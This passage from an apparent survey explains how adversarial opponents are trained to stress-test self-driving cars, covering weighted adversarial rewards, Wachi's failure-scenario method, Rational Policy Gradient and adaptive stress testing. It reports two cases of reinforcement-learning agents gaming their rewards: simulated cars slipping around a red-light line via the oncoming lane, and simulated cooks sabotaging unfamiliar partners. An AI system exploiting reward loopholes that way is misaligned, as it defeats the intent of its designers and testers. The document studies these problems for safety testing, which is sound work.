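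An ego agent can also overfit to recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies in replayed traffic. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% there, but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A low failure rate is weak evidence of safety whenever the ego agent is tested against the opponents it trained with, whether copies or recordings.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

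A car rewarded for reaching its destination without a crash can drive well in many ways, most of which aren't human. Unless the reward rules it out, the car could drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cornelisse and colleagues tried to make self-play produce more human-like driving with as little human data as possible. They call their method *spiced self-play*.

They first trained a network, the *anchor*, to imitate 200 recordings of expert human drivers. Each lasts 9 seconds, which makes 30 minutes altogether. The anchor was a poor driver and completed only 37% of replay scenarios without a collision or leaving the road. They then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, while minimising

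$$L(\theta) = L_{PPO}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

Here $L_{PPO}$ is the usual PPO training loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy, $o$ is what a car observes, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two networks' action probabilities are identical, and it grows when the policy gives little probability to an action the anchor often takes. Training can therefore move the policy away from human behavior where that earns enough reward, but the penalty discourages changes that earn no extra reward.

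The table gives the percentage of episodes with each kind of failure, on 10,000 scenarios that the policies had not trained on.

| Human data | Collision, copies | Collision, replay | At-fault collision, replay | Left the road, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
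| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the at-fault rate by two thirds, and sixty times as much data did not lower it further. But the policy also left the road more often, so the share of replay episodes it completed without any failure hardly changed (96.7% before, 96.8% after).

Collisions that were not the ego agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Driving speed may explain this. The policy without human data finished its episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, and policies with human data took 6.4 seconds. A car driving at a human pace stays among the recorded cars, which can't brake for it, instead of leaving them behind.

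Human data also made the crashes milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the sudden change in the ego car's speed at impact, which predicts injury well. This change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of at-fault collisions without human data and in 2.0% with it. Policies with human data also followed at greater distances, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in.

The ego car still crashed in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenarios where its path crossed other paths most often, its at-fault crash rate in replay was 4.9% without human data and 2.6% with 30 minutes of it. Some of those crashes were almost physically impossible to avoid because recorded cars cut in abruptly.

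Imitation alone doesn't have the same effect. SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, had an at-fault rate of 1.6% in replay but collided in 6.1% of episodes when driving among copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025), a method related to spiced self-play, uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

### Taking advantage of a car that always gives way

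If the ego agent always gives way, a best-response opponent learns that it can safely go first. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the same reasoning to people at crosswalks, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The argument reduces to one inequality. Suppose waiting costs a pedestrian $w$ seconds, a collision is as bad as losing $C$ seconds, and an approaching car fails to stop with probability $q$. Stepping out is worthwhile if

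$$qC < w$$

If waiting takes 10 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, a pedestrian should step out only if fewer than one car in 100,000 would fail to stop. Drunk and distracted drivers make stepping out too risky on many streets, so people wait even where they have the right of way. If a car reliably stops, waiting gains the pedestrian nothing. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball expects cyclists to take the lane for the same reason, and automated cars to cut in front of one another. The likely failure is a car that makes no progress, which a collision count won't include.

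The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, a point The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* attributes to Millard-Ball. This condition is easy to overlook in a simulator, because an opponent that trains against one frozen ego agent never has to make this distinction. To represent a street with both human and automated drivers, a tester can add cars that yield less readily but look the same to the opponent.

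Whether opponents exploit the ego agent also depends on their own rewards. One version of the game in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives a road user 18 for yielding to a car that goes and 15 for yielding to a car that stops. Walking out earns 0 if the car stops and −500 if it doesn't. Yielding is therefore best whatever the car does, so road users don't exploit the car. A test that gives opponents rewards like these will never show that the ego agent is easy to exploit.

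One remedy is a car that occasionally does not yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, programmed a small passenger vehicle with the Sequential Chicken model. In the model, the vehicle and the pedestrian repeatedly choose to go slow or fast as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks but is never certain to yield, so some threat remains.

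They tested it with 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. When somebody had to give way, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how often pedestrians would go first on a street. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had gone first and further away if the vehicle had, which pushes the result towards an even split. The vehicle also moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a safety operator on board could stop it instantly.

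Three emergency stops during the experiment are more informative. Each pedestrian later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no operator. Three people are a small sample, but they behaved as Millard-Ball's argument predicts pedestrians will when they believe a vehicle will stop.

Reports from real streets point in both directions:

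- *Defense Against the Dark Cars* describes people harassing a car that only appeared driverless, in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive.
- A driver in Austin said she regularly cuts off Waymo's cars, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*.
- Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, relays a journalist's account of more than a dozen occasions when Waymo's cars drove past as he tried to cross a street in San Francisco.
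- WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes one that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting its turn.

These anecdotes show that some people exploit cautious cars, but not how often. They also suggest that the cars' caution varies.

### Loopholes in the opponents' own reward

Opponents with their own goals pursue them exactly as the reward defines them. When the Tartu policies were trained, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it on red. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to use that lane to drive around the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

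Sisask and colleagues discovered this in CARLA. They inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 16% were evasions of this kind, while the rest came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's. In those cases, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training rule allowed this, but CARLA penalises a car that has not yet fully entered the junction.

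If these policies served as opponents, the ego agent would meet cars in the wrong lane at red lights. Some human drivers do that too, but the tester would be measuring the effect of a short line in the simulator. If the ego agent did the same and the test counted violations using the training rule, the test would miss these violations. Scoring the test with rules not used in training is an easy way to guard against this.

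Stop signs illustrate the opposite mistake, in which a high count of violations exaggerates the danger. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for failing to stop. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or the car did not need to interact with one | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
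| The car did not stop, and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

All 117 broke the law, but only about 16 were dangerous. The researchers could change the reward for red lights fairly easily, for example by penalising a car for driving through the junction on red. A reward for yielding at a stop line is harder to write because they have no general way yet to recognise whether a car has yielded properly.

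Even a reward without an obvious loophole can produce odd drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues used +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and a discount factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second. Suppose a risky manoeuvre gets a car to its goal in 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4, and a crash would happen at about the time it would have arrived. Taking the risk then pays as long as

$$0.99^{38}(1 - 2p) > 0.99^{64}$$

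where $p$ is the probability of a crash. This holds for any $p$ below about 11%. Few real manoeuvres offer that choice, and the trained policies crashed far less often than that. But no sane driver would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash to save 2.6 seconds, and opponents with this reward have an incentive to. It helps to explain why the policies without human data drove so fast.

### Recklessness, malice and mistakes

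Opponents with sensible rewards of their own are well suited to testing merging, overtaking, narrow roads and junctions, where two people reasonably want the same piece of road. They could also reproduce the conflict behind the school bus failures, if the simulator includes a bus and its stop arm. They are less likely to drive recklessly, hostilely or inattentively.

Randomising reward weights makes some opponents reckless. In the Tartu study, each car's collision weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. About 19% of random pairs would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such cars were involved in 49% of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because avoiding a crash takes cooperation, which limits what one careful driver can do. A careful ego agent may therefore have been unable to prevent many of these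 crashes.

Distelzweig and colleagues accept that randomising the weights made Gigaflow's policy robust, but note that this took an enormous training run and that somebody still has to choose the range of weights.

Human driving data contains human conventions but very few mistakes. Half an hour of driving covers perhaps 20 km, and people drive more than a thousand times that distance between crashes. The recordings used in spiced self-play also came from expert drivers. *TerraZero* argues that tying self-play to recordings keeps it from exploring freely beyond them, which matters in a test because the most informative opponents may be unusual.

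Trained opponents don't get distracted as human drivers do, so testers need to add inattention separately. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest making some cars "blind" by hiding other road users from them during training. This could also be useful in a test, because a blind car is still trained to arrive safely but may pull out in front of someone it hasn't seen.

Opponents that pursue only their own goals are even less likely to act maliciously. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that two men stood in front of a Waymo car while they asked its passenger for her number. A simulated pedestrian rewarded for reaching the other side of the street would have kept walking instead of blocking the car.

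## Opponents that combine their own goals with an adversarial reward

To get an opponent that seeks failures but still drives sensibly, many testers use the weighted sum of its own reward and an adversarial reward:

$$G_{own} + \alpha\, G_{adv}$$

Wachi calls the first part the personal reward and, in talk slides, lists what it should discourage, such as unrealistic traffic violations and damage from hitting other cars or objects. The weighted sum is still in use. For example, *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) adds a weighted adversarial reward to a reward based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh other people's outcomes against their own.

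### What each weight selects

In the earlier example with five manoeuvres, let the adversarial reward be the probability of a collision. Each manoeuvre's score is then its return plus $\alpha$ times that probability.

| Manoeuvre | $\alpha$ = 0 | $\alpha$ = 5 | $\alpha$ = 10 | $\alpha$ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Assertive cut-in | 9 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Cut in at a legal gap, then brake | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 16 |
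| Crawl ahead | 2 | 2.05 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Ram | −10 | −5.1 | −0.2 | 19.4 |
| Opponent's choice | Assertive cut-in | Assertive cut-in | Cut in, then brake | Ram |

Cutting in and braking gives the opponent a higher reward than the assertive cut-in when $7 + 0.30\alpha > 9 + 0.02\alpha$, or $\alpha$ above about 7.1. Ramming gives a higher reward than either when $-10 + 0.98\alpha > 7 + 0.30\alpha$, or $\alpha$ above 25. Between those values, the opponent cuts in and brakes, the one manoeuvre that a good driver would have survived but the tested driver often doesn't.

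The weight $\alpha$ is the most return of its own that the opponent will give up for one more crash. Braking after the cut-in lowers the opponent's return by 2 points and adds 0.28 crashes per episode, or 7.1 points per added crash. Ramming lowers it by another 17 points and adds another 0.68 crashes, or 25 points per added crash. At any positive $\alpha$, the opponent never keeps its lane or crawls, because the assertive cut-in gives it a higher return and causes more crashes.

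The two thresholds depend on the scale of the opponent's own returns. If the tester multiplied every own return by ten, the thresholds would become 71 and 250. A value of $\alpha$ copied from another test therefore can't be interpreted without knowing that test's reward scale.

The adversarial reward can also do less than it appears to. Suppose the opponent's own reward includes a penalty $P$ for crashing, and the ego agent can fail only by colliding with the opponent. Both terms then concern the same event. If $G_{task}$ is the rest of the opponent's own return, the sum becomes

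$$G_{task} - (P - \alpha)F$$

An opponent with a penalty $P$ of 20 and an $\alpha$ of 15 has the same incentives as an ordinary driver with a penalty of 5. It is careless rather than hostile, and seeks crashes only when $\alpha$ exceeds $P$. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes a related criticism of models that place drivers on a single scale between concern for themselves and concern for others, because such a scale doesn't separate selfish drivers from reckless ones, who also care little about their own safety.

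If the ego agent can fail alone, for example by hitting a barrier, the opponent can earn the adversarial reward without receiving its own crash penalty.

### Manoeuvres that no weight selects

Suppose braking after the cut-in delayed the opponent more, reducing its own return from 7 to 3. Braking would then beat the assertive cut-in only above $\alpha = 21.4$, but ramming would beat braking above 19.1. The opponent would switch directly from cutting in to ramming at about 19.8, so the tester would not see the braking manoeuvre at any weight.

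*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the general result that a weighted sum can select only policies on the *convex hull*. If each manoeuvre is plotted as a point, with collision probability on one axis and the opponent's own return on the other, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A weighted sum finds the points that touch the band on its upper-right side and misses any that lie in a dent between them.

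*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that varying the weights does find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives, provided policies may choose at random. This does little to help a tester. In the modified example, an opponent that rams in 29% of episodes and otherwise cuts in also causes a collision 30% of the time. Its own return averages about 3.5, so it scores better than the braking manoeuvre, but about 95% of its crashes come from ramming.

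Setting a minimum for the opponent's own return can reveal failures that are missed when that return is only weighted against the adversarial reward. For example, the tester could have the opponent cause as many crashes as it can while keeping its own return at 3 or above. The minimum has to apply to each manoeuvre separately. If it applied only to the average, the opponent could offset occasional rammings with high-return trips in between.

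### Finding a useful weight

Testers can find a useful $\alpha$ by training opponents at several values and comparing them. It makes sense to start at zero, since an opponent that drives badly without an adversarial reward won't improve when it gets one. Srinivasan and colleagues had trouble with the non-adversarial part of their reward. With a large reward for speed, the cars learned only to accelerate and soon crashed. With a smaller one, they learned to change lanes but then did so endlessly. A constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane finally produced reasonable behaviour.

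The tester can then raise $\alpha$ by a constant factor. The useful range in the example runs from 7.1 to 25, a factor of 3.5, so tripling $\alpha$ each time can't skip it. Quadrupling can: an opponent trained at 1.6, 6.4 and 25.6 would cut in, cut in again and then ram. The signs to look for are:

| Weight | Ego agent's failures | Opponent's own return | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | About as rare as at $\alpha$ = 0 | Near its maximum | 2% and 9 |
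| Useful | Much more common | Slightly lower | 30% and 7 |
| Too high | Nearly constant | Collapses | 98% and −10 |

*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* reports results for five levels of hostility. Its system, ExamPPO, trains one opponent for all five and gives it the level as an input. The adversarial reward increases when the opponent slows or stops the ego car, brakes hard close to it or blocks its path. The opponent can only slow down, cruise or speed up. The table gives collision rates for three ego cars at a junction without traffic lights. One follows rules. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, and one of them has a memory of earlier observations.

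| Level | Adversarial weight ÷ own weight | Rule-based car | PPO car | PPO car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

At level 3, the opponent pulled ahead of the ego car and braked sharply in its path. At level 4 it lingered in the ego car's lane, and at level 5 it almost stopped there. Level 3 looks the most useful because it distinguishes between the three cars without defeating all of them.

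The increase at level 3 isn't due to the weights alone, though, because the switch from penalising collisions to rewarding them also happens between levels 2 and 3. Isolating the effect of $\alpha$ requires keeping everything else fixed. Collision counts can also mislead when comparing levels. The PPO car had no collisions at level 1 but completed its task only 62% of the time. On a simulated highway, the rule-based car's collision rate fell from 20% at level 3 to 12% at level 4, while the share of episodes in which the opponent disrupted it rose from 42% to 54%.

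These rates are rough. In a separate comparison, ExamPPO caused collisions in 96% of episodes against a PPO car at level 3, compared with 44% in the table. Removing an attention mechanism from the opponent's network cut the 96% to 42%, and an opponent adapted from a highway study by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella caused collisions in only 6%. A low failure rate may mean that the weight is too low or that the opponent has learned badly.

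Training a separate opponent for each weight takes a lot of compute. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training two versions of a traffic trajectory generator, one that leans towards causing failures and one that leans towards realism. Testers can then average the two networks' parameters in whatever proportion they want, without further training.

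| Adversarial weight | Success against a replayed car | Penalty for unrealistic behaviour | Success against a car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 13.7% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 28.4% |

Against the replayed car, raising the adversarial weight from 0 to 0.5 tripled the success rate with little loss of realism. Above 0.5, each extra percentage point of success reduced realism about eight times as much. Against the learned car, going from 0 to 0.5 added only 2.5 points, so a weight that suits one ego agent may be much too low for another.

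Giving the adversarial reward more weight doesn't always improve a test. *Video2Track* (2026) generates encounters that should come within a chosen time of a collision. Raising the adversarial weight at first brought the encounters closer to this target, but the improvement was not consistent, and the higher weights tended to require harsher acceleration. Recording the opponent's acceleration at each weight would show how much harsher it becomes.

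### Wachi's Failure-Scenario Maker

Wachi's Failure-Scenario Maker, the source of the 3.4% and 98.0% failure rates quoted at the beginning, uses the weighted sum but changes how the opponents learn from it. The simulated road had two lanes in the same direction. The rule-based ego car followed a path that a person had demonstrated and kept its distance from any car that came too close. The opponents earned their own reward for staying near the same path and driving fast.

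The opponents learned only at the end of an episode whether the ego car had failed. With several opponents, that doesn't show which of them caused the failure or which of their actions mattered.

To find which opponents caused a failure, Wachi reruns the episode with only some of them present. The first reruns each include the ego car and one opponent. If the ego car still fails, that opponent is a class 1 contributor. The next reruns use pairs of the remaining opponents, and if a pair makes the ego car fail, both are class 2 contributors. Checking singles and pairs takes at most 15 reruns with five opponents, while checking groups of up to three takes at most 175 with ten. Wachi argues that small groups are usually enough because traffic accidents tend to involve few cars.

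Removing one opponent car from a rerun can change how the others drive, because they react to what they observe. A car that contributed to the original crash may therefore do nothing harmful in the rerun.

The next step divides the reward over time. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the ego car and the main contributor at step $t$. This opponent receives

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{e^{-\beta d_t}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta d_k}}$$

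In Wachi's simpler experiment, $\beta$ was 2. If the opponent was 3, 2 and then 1 unit away in a three-step episode, it would get 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the reward in those steps. Other contributors receive less, depending on their distance and class.

These shares always add up to 1, and the opponent gets them only if the ego car fails, so it can't collect reward just by staying close, as it could with some of the closeness rewards described earlier. The weakness is that the cars may not be closest at the decisive moment. If a car blocked the ego car's escape route ten seconds before the crash and then drove off, its blocking actions would get almost no credit.

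Finally, Wachi stores successful and failed episodes separately. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. If the ego car fails in 3.4% of episodes, a random batch of 1,024 samples would contain about 35 from failures. In the simpler experiment, Wachi instead took half of each batch from failures for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that.

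The table shows the driving results with one opponent. Each row gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each car failed.

| Training | Ego car failed | Opponent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Plain weighted sum | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Weighted sum, separate buffers | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Weighted sum, reward divided over time | 42.3 | 1.8 |
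| Weighted sum, reward divided over time, contributors identified | 65.6 | 2.0 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 |

The plain weighted sum and the full method have the same objective, and Wachi used the same parameters for both. They differ only in training, yet the ego car's failure rate was 5.4% with the plain weighted sum and 78.1% with the full method. A tester who used only the plain weighted sum would probably have concluded that the ego car coped well with sensible but hostile drivers, or would have raised $\alpha$ when the problem was the learning algorithm.

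In the simpler experiment, in which dots moved towards goals on a plane, the failure rate rose even more, from 8.6% to 95.6%. With two opponents on the road, it rose from 6.9% to 84.5%, and each opponent still failed in fewer than 4% of episodes.

In the driving results, identifying contributors seems to have raised the rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. This is puzzling because there was only one opponent, so a rerun should add almost no information. The simpler experiment shows a similar rise. Luck in training or some other difference between the versions may be responsible, so it would be unwise to credit each technique with the exact gain shown in the table.

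The opponent's low failure rate is the best evidence that the full method taught it more than ramming. The opponent failed in only 2.8% of episodes, so in at least 75.3% the ego car failed and the opponent did not. In one example, the opponent passes in the left lane and the ego car hits a rock, probably because its rule for keeping its distance pushed it off its path.

An unharmed opponent doesn't prove that the ego car could have avoided failure. A lorry can swerve into another car's lane and back without being damaged. Wachi treats a low opponent failure rate as a sign that the situation was natural and therefore useful, which is reasonable as a first filter. A separate validity rule is needed to determine whether the ego car could have braked before the rock.

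The failures may not all have been crashes. In the paper, Wachi describes the opponents' aim as causing an accident or a very late arrival, but the slides define failure as a collision with a car or object. If late arrivals count, an opponent might earn part of its reward by delaying the ego car, although its own reward for speed discourages that. Reporting collisions and late arrivals separately would settle the question.

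### When both agents want the same thing

The weighted sum helps much less in a fully cooperative task. Lauffer and colleagues give as an example a small game in which both players receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D | Opponent plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the ego agent always plays A. An opponent that plays D is interesting because D is sensible and would work well with B, so the ego agent fails only because it never plays B. An opponent that plays E causes a bad outcome whatever the ego agent does.

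With a weighted sum, the opponent maximizes its own reward plus $\alpha$ times the adversarial reward, which here is minus the ego agent's reward. Both agents receive the same reward $r$, so the opponent's total is $r - \alpha r = (1 - \alpha)r$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the opponent plays C and cooperates. If $\alpha$ is above 1, it plays E. At exactly 1, every choice scores zero, so no weight makes D the single best choice.

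A bonus for a specific event would work better here. Suppose the opponent receives a bonus of $\alpha$ whenever the ego agent fails, meaning it scores less than 1. The opponent then scores 1 for C, $\alpha$ for D and $\alpha - 1$ for E. It plays D for any $\alpha$ above 1, because making the failure worse earns it nothing extra. In longer tasks, it is harder to specify an event that distinguishes an incompatible partner from a saboteur.

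Sabotage is common enough in cooperative tasks to distort results. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of simulated cooks to score well together and badly with members of other pairs, a standard way to produce varied partners. Without the safeguard described below, cooks scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because they blocked the plates whenever they were paired with an unfamiliar cook, not because they had learned incompatible ways of working. With the safeguard, they scored 240 with unfamiliar cooks too.

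*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures sabotage directly by adding a boundary to a simple cooperative game and ending the episode if an agent crosses it. An agent rewarded for scoring low with a stranger can cross the boundary, so the share of episodes that end early shows how often it sabotages the game. A tester could do the same in other cooperative tasks by adding an obvious way to spoil the episode and counting how often the opponent uses it.

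### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues' safeguard is the best-reply rule described earlier. In the notation used for zero-sum opponents, the opponent with policy $\nu$ solves

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi_{ego}, \nu) \quad \text{such that } \nu \text{ is a best response to some partner } \mu$$

The partner $\mu$ need not resemble the ego agent. In the small game, D is a best response to a partner that plays B, and C is a best response to a partner that plays A. E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. D does more harm than C to an ego agent that plays A.

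It would be hopeless to check every possible partner in a larger game. Lauffer and colleagues instead train a partner for the opponent, which they call a *manipulator*. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, repeats these steps:

1. A copy of the opponent plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward of its own.
2. The updated copy plays with the frozen ego agent.
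3. The manipulator changes its behaviour so that the opponent's next learning steps will lower the ego agent's reward.
4. The actual opponent takes a learning step with the manipulator.

The opponent's objective is almost entirely to do well with its current partner, while the manipulator's is to make the ego agent fail. The manipulator plays B to draw the opponent towards D. It cannot make E attractive, because E yields −1 with every partner. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the opponent.

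The third step is the difficult one because it requires estimating how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would alter what the opponent learns, which means calculating gradients through the opponent's learning steps. These estimates are noisy, so Lauffer and colleagues needed large batches of episodes. Adding manipulators made one of their algorithms about three times slower.

An opponent trained only with the manipulator may behave clumsily with the ego agent simply because the situations are new to it. To avoid this, Lauffer and colleagues add a little training with the ego agent, weighted at 0.1 in the kitchen game and 0.15 in the coin-collecting game. Too much of this training would cancel the manipulator's influence.

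Lauffer and colleagues also tested the seven ego agents from the coin game with two restricted opponents. One minimised the ego agent's reward, and the other maximised the ego agent's *regret*, the difference between its reward and that of another agent trained to play well with the same opponent. The table shows four of the seven agents.

| How the ego agent was trained | Score in training | Zero-sum adversary | Restricted, minimises reward | Restricted, maximises regret |
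|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Restricted diversity training | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a restricted reward-minimising opponent | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a restricted regret-maximising opponent | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Unlike the zero-sum adversary, the regret-maximising opponent reveals clear differences between the agents. The agent trained by self-play is among the weakest. The results partly reflect the agents' training, since the two that did best had trained against restricted opponents.

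The restricted opponent that minimised reward missed the weakness almost completely. The self-play agent scored 0.96 against it but only 0.16 in the next column, so a far more damaging opponent was available under the same restriction. Lauffer and colleagues describe this attack as inconsistent at finding weaknesses. An opponent that is kept sensible therefore still needs to be well trained, as did the opponent with the weighted sum in Wachi's test.

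The restriction is also approximate. The opponent learns to do better with its manipulator, but Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it reaches a best response. An opponent that stopped learning too early could play poorly with every partner.

### Two meanings of sensible driving

The weighted sum measures how much an opponent loses by its behaviour with this particular ego agent, while Rational Policy Gradient requires the behaviour to be the best choice with at least one partner. These criteria can give different results, and the legal cut-in followed by braking may be an example. A moderate $\alpha$ allows it because the opponent loses only 2 points. But if there is nothing on the road to brake for, braking may not be the best choice with any partner, and a strict best-response rule would exclude it. Real drivers do brake for no good reason, so a tester would probably want to keep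 this behaviour.

In other cases the best-response rule is more permissive than a weighted sum. Lauffer and colleagues apply the rule to a version of chicken in which a player who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, and both lose 10 if neither does. The restricted adversary always goes straight, as an unrestricted one would. The rule permits this because going straight is the best reply to a player who swerves. It would also permit this against an ego agent that never swerves, even though both would then crash every time. A weighted sum with a small $\alpha$ would make the opponent swerve against that agent, since it would lose 10 by going straight.

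So the best-response rule allows a driving test to include inconsiderate drivers, such as one who pulls out because most people would brake, which is a common and dangerous habit. In a purely competitive game, the rule excludes no useful opponents, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the ego agent.

For driving, the weighted sum is currently more practical than Rational Policy Gradient because Wachi and others have tried it there and it needs no manipulator. Rational Policy Gradient suits tasks in which both agents depend on each other to succeed, such as two robots carrying a table. In these tasks, the ego agent's failure lowers the opponent's own reward so much that adding an adversarial reward tends to make the opponent either help or sabotage the ego agent.

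Some requirements fit neither scheme and are easier to impose as fixed rules. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and Deshmukh (2019) give the opponents explicit constraints that describe reasonable behaviour, and train them to make the ego agent break a formal specification while obeying those constraints themselves. The tester has to write the constraints by hand, but can then see exactly what the opponents were forbidden to do.

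Nie and colleagues argue against using a weighted penalty to enforce a rule that must never be broken. With a large enough adversarial weight, the adversarial reward can outweigh the penalty, and the generator may still produce a trajectory through a building. Their method ranks every trajectory that respects the map above every trajectory that doesn't, and weighs failure against realism only among those that respect it. Almost 90% of its trajectories stayed within the map's rules. A weighted penalty did worse, and with no map rule, the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road.

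## Searching for the most likely failures

The weighted sum has no term for how often real drivers behave as the opponent does. In the example with five manoeuvres, multiplying the share of human drivers who perform a manoeuvre by its collision probability gives the expected rate of crashes from that manoeuvre in ordinary traffic.

| Manoeuvre | Share of human drivers | Collision probability | Crashes per million encounters | Share of all crashes |
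|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Assertive cut-in | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1,800 | 52% |
| Cut in at a legal gap, then brake | 0.005 | 0.30 | 1,500 | 44% |
| Crawl ahead | 0.0049 | 0.01 | 49 | 1% |
| Ram | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 98 | 3% |

An opponent that always rams would cause a crash in 98% of its episodes, but ramming accounts for 3% of the risk. Cutting in and then braking accounts for 44%, although only one driver in 200 does it.

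Adaptive stress testing, the method behind the likelihood-weighted objective, uses such frequencies to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Here it would return the assertive cut-in. The braking manoeuvre is almost as likely, so a tester should search for several likely failures.

### How improbable actions lower the reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in its original setting, aircraft collision avoidance. The search controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as the wind or the pilots' behavior in an aircraft test. In a driving test, it can control a pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor errors. The reward is the sum of log-probabilities described earlier, with a penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Lee and colleagues set this penalty to $d$, a measure of how far the episode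 was from a failure.

An action with probability 0.1 reduces the total reward by 2.3 points, so two of them reduce it by 4.6, as much as a single action with probability 0.01. Lee and colleagues don't discount later rewards, because discounting would make the penalty for an improbable action smaller the later the action came.

The units of $d$ can determine whether the penalty is large enough. One near-collision that Lee and colleagues found has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which lowers its score by about 40 points. They count a near-collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so aircraft that avoid one are at least 100 feet apart. If $d$ is in feet, the penalty for avoiding a near-collision is at least 100 points. If $d$ is in metres, the penalty could be as small as 30 points, and an uneventful flight might then score higher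 than the near-collision.

Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one, so its probability is an upper bound for the rest. The bound applies to each sequence of events separately, not to their total. For example, the most likely crash might have a probability of one in 10,000, while another kind of crash can happen in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The second kind is ten times as likely overall, but the search would not rank any of its sequences first. The bound can also fail if the search stops at a local optimum, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

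### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. The search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

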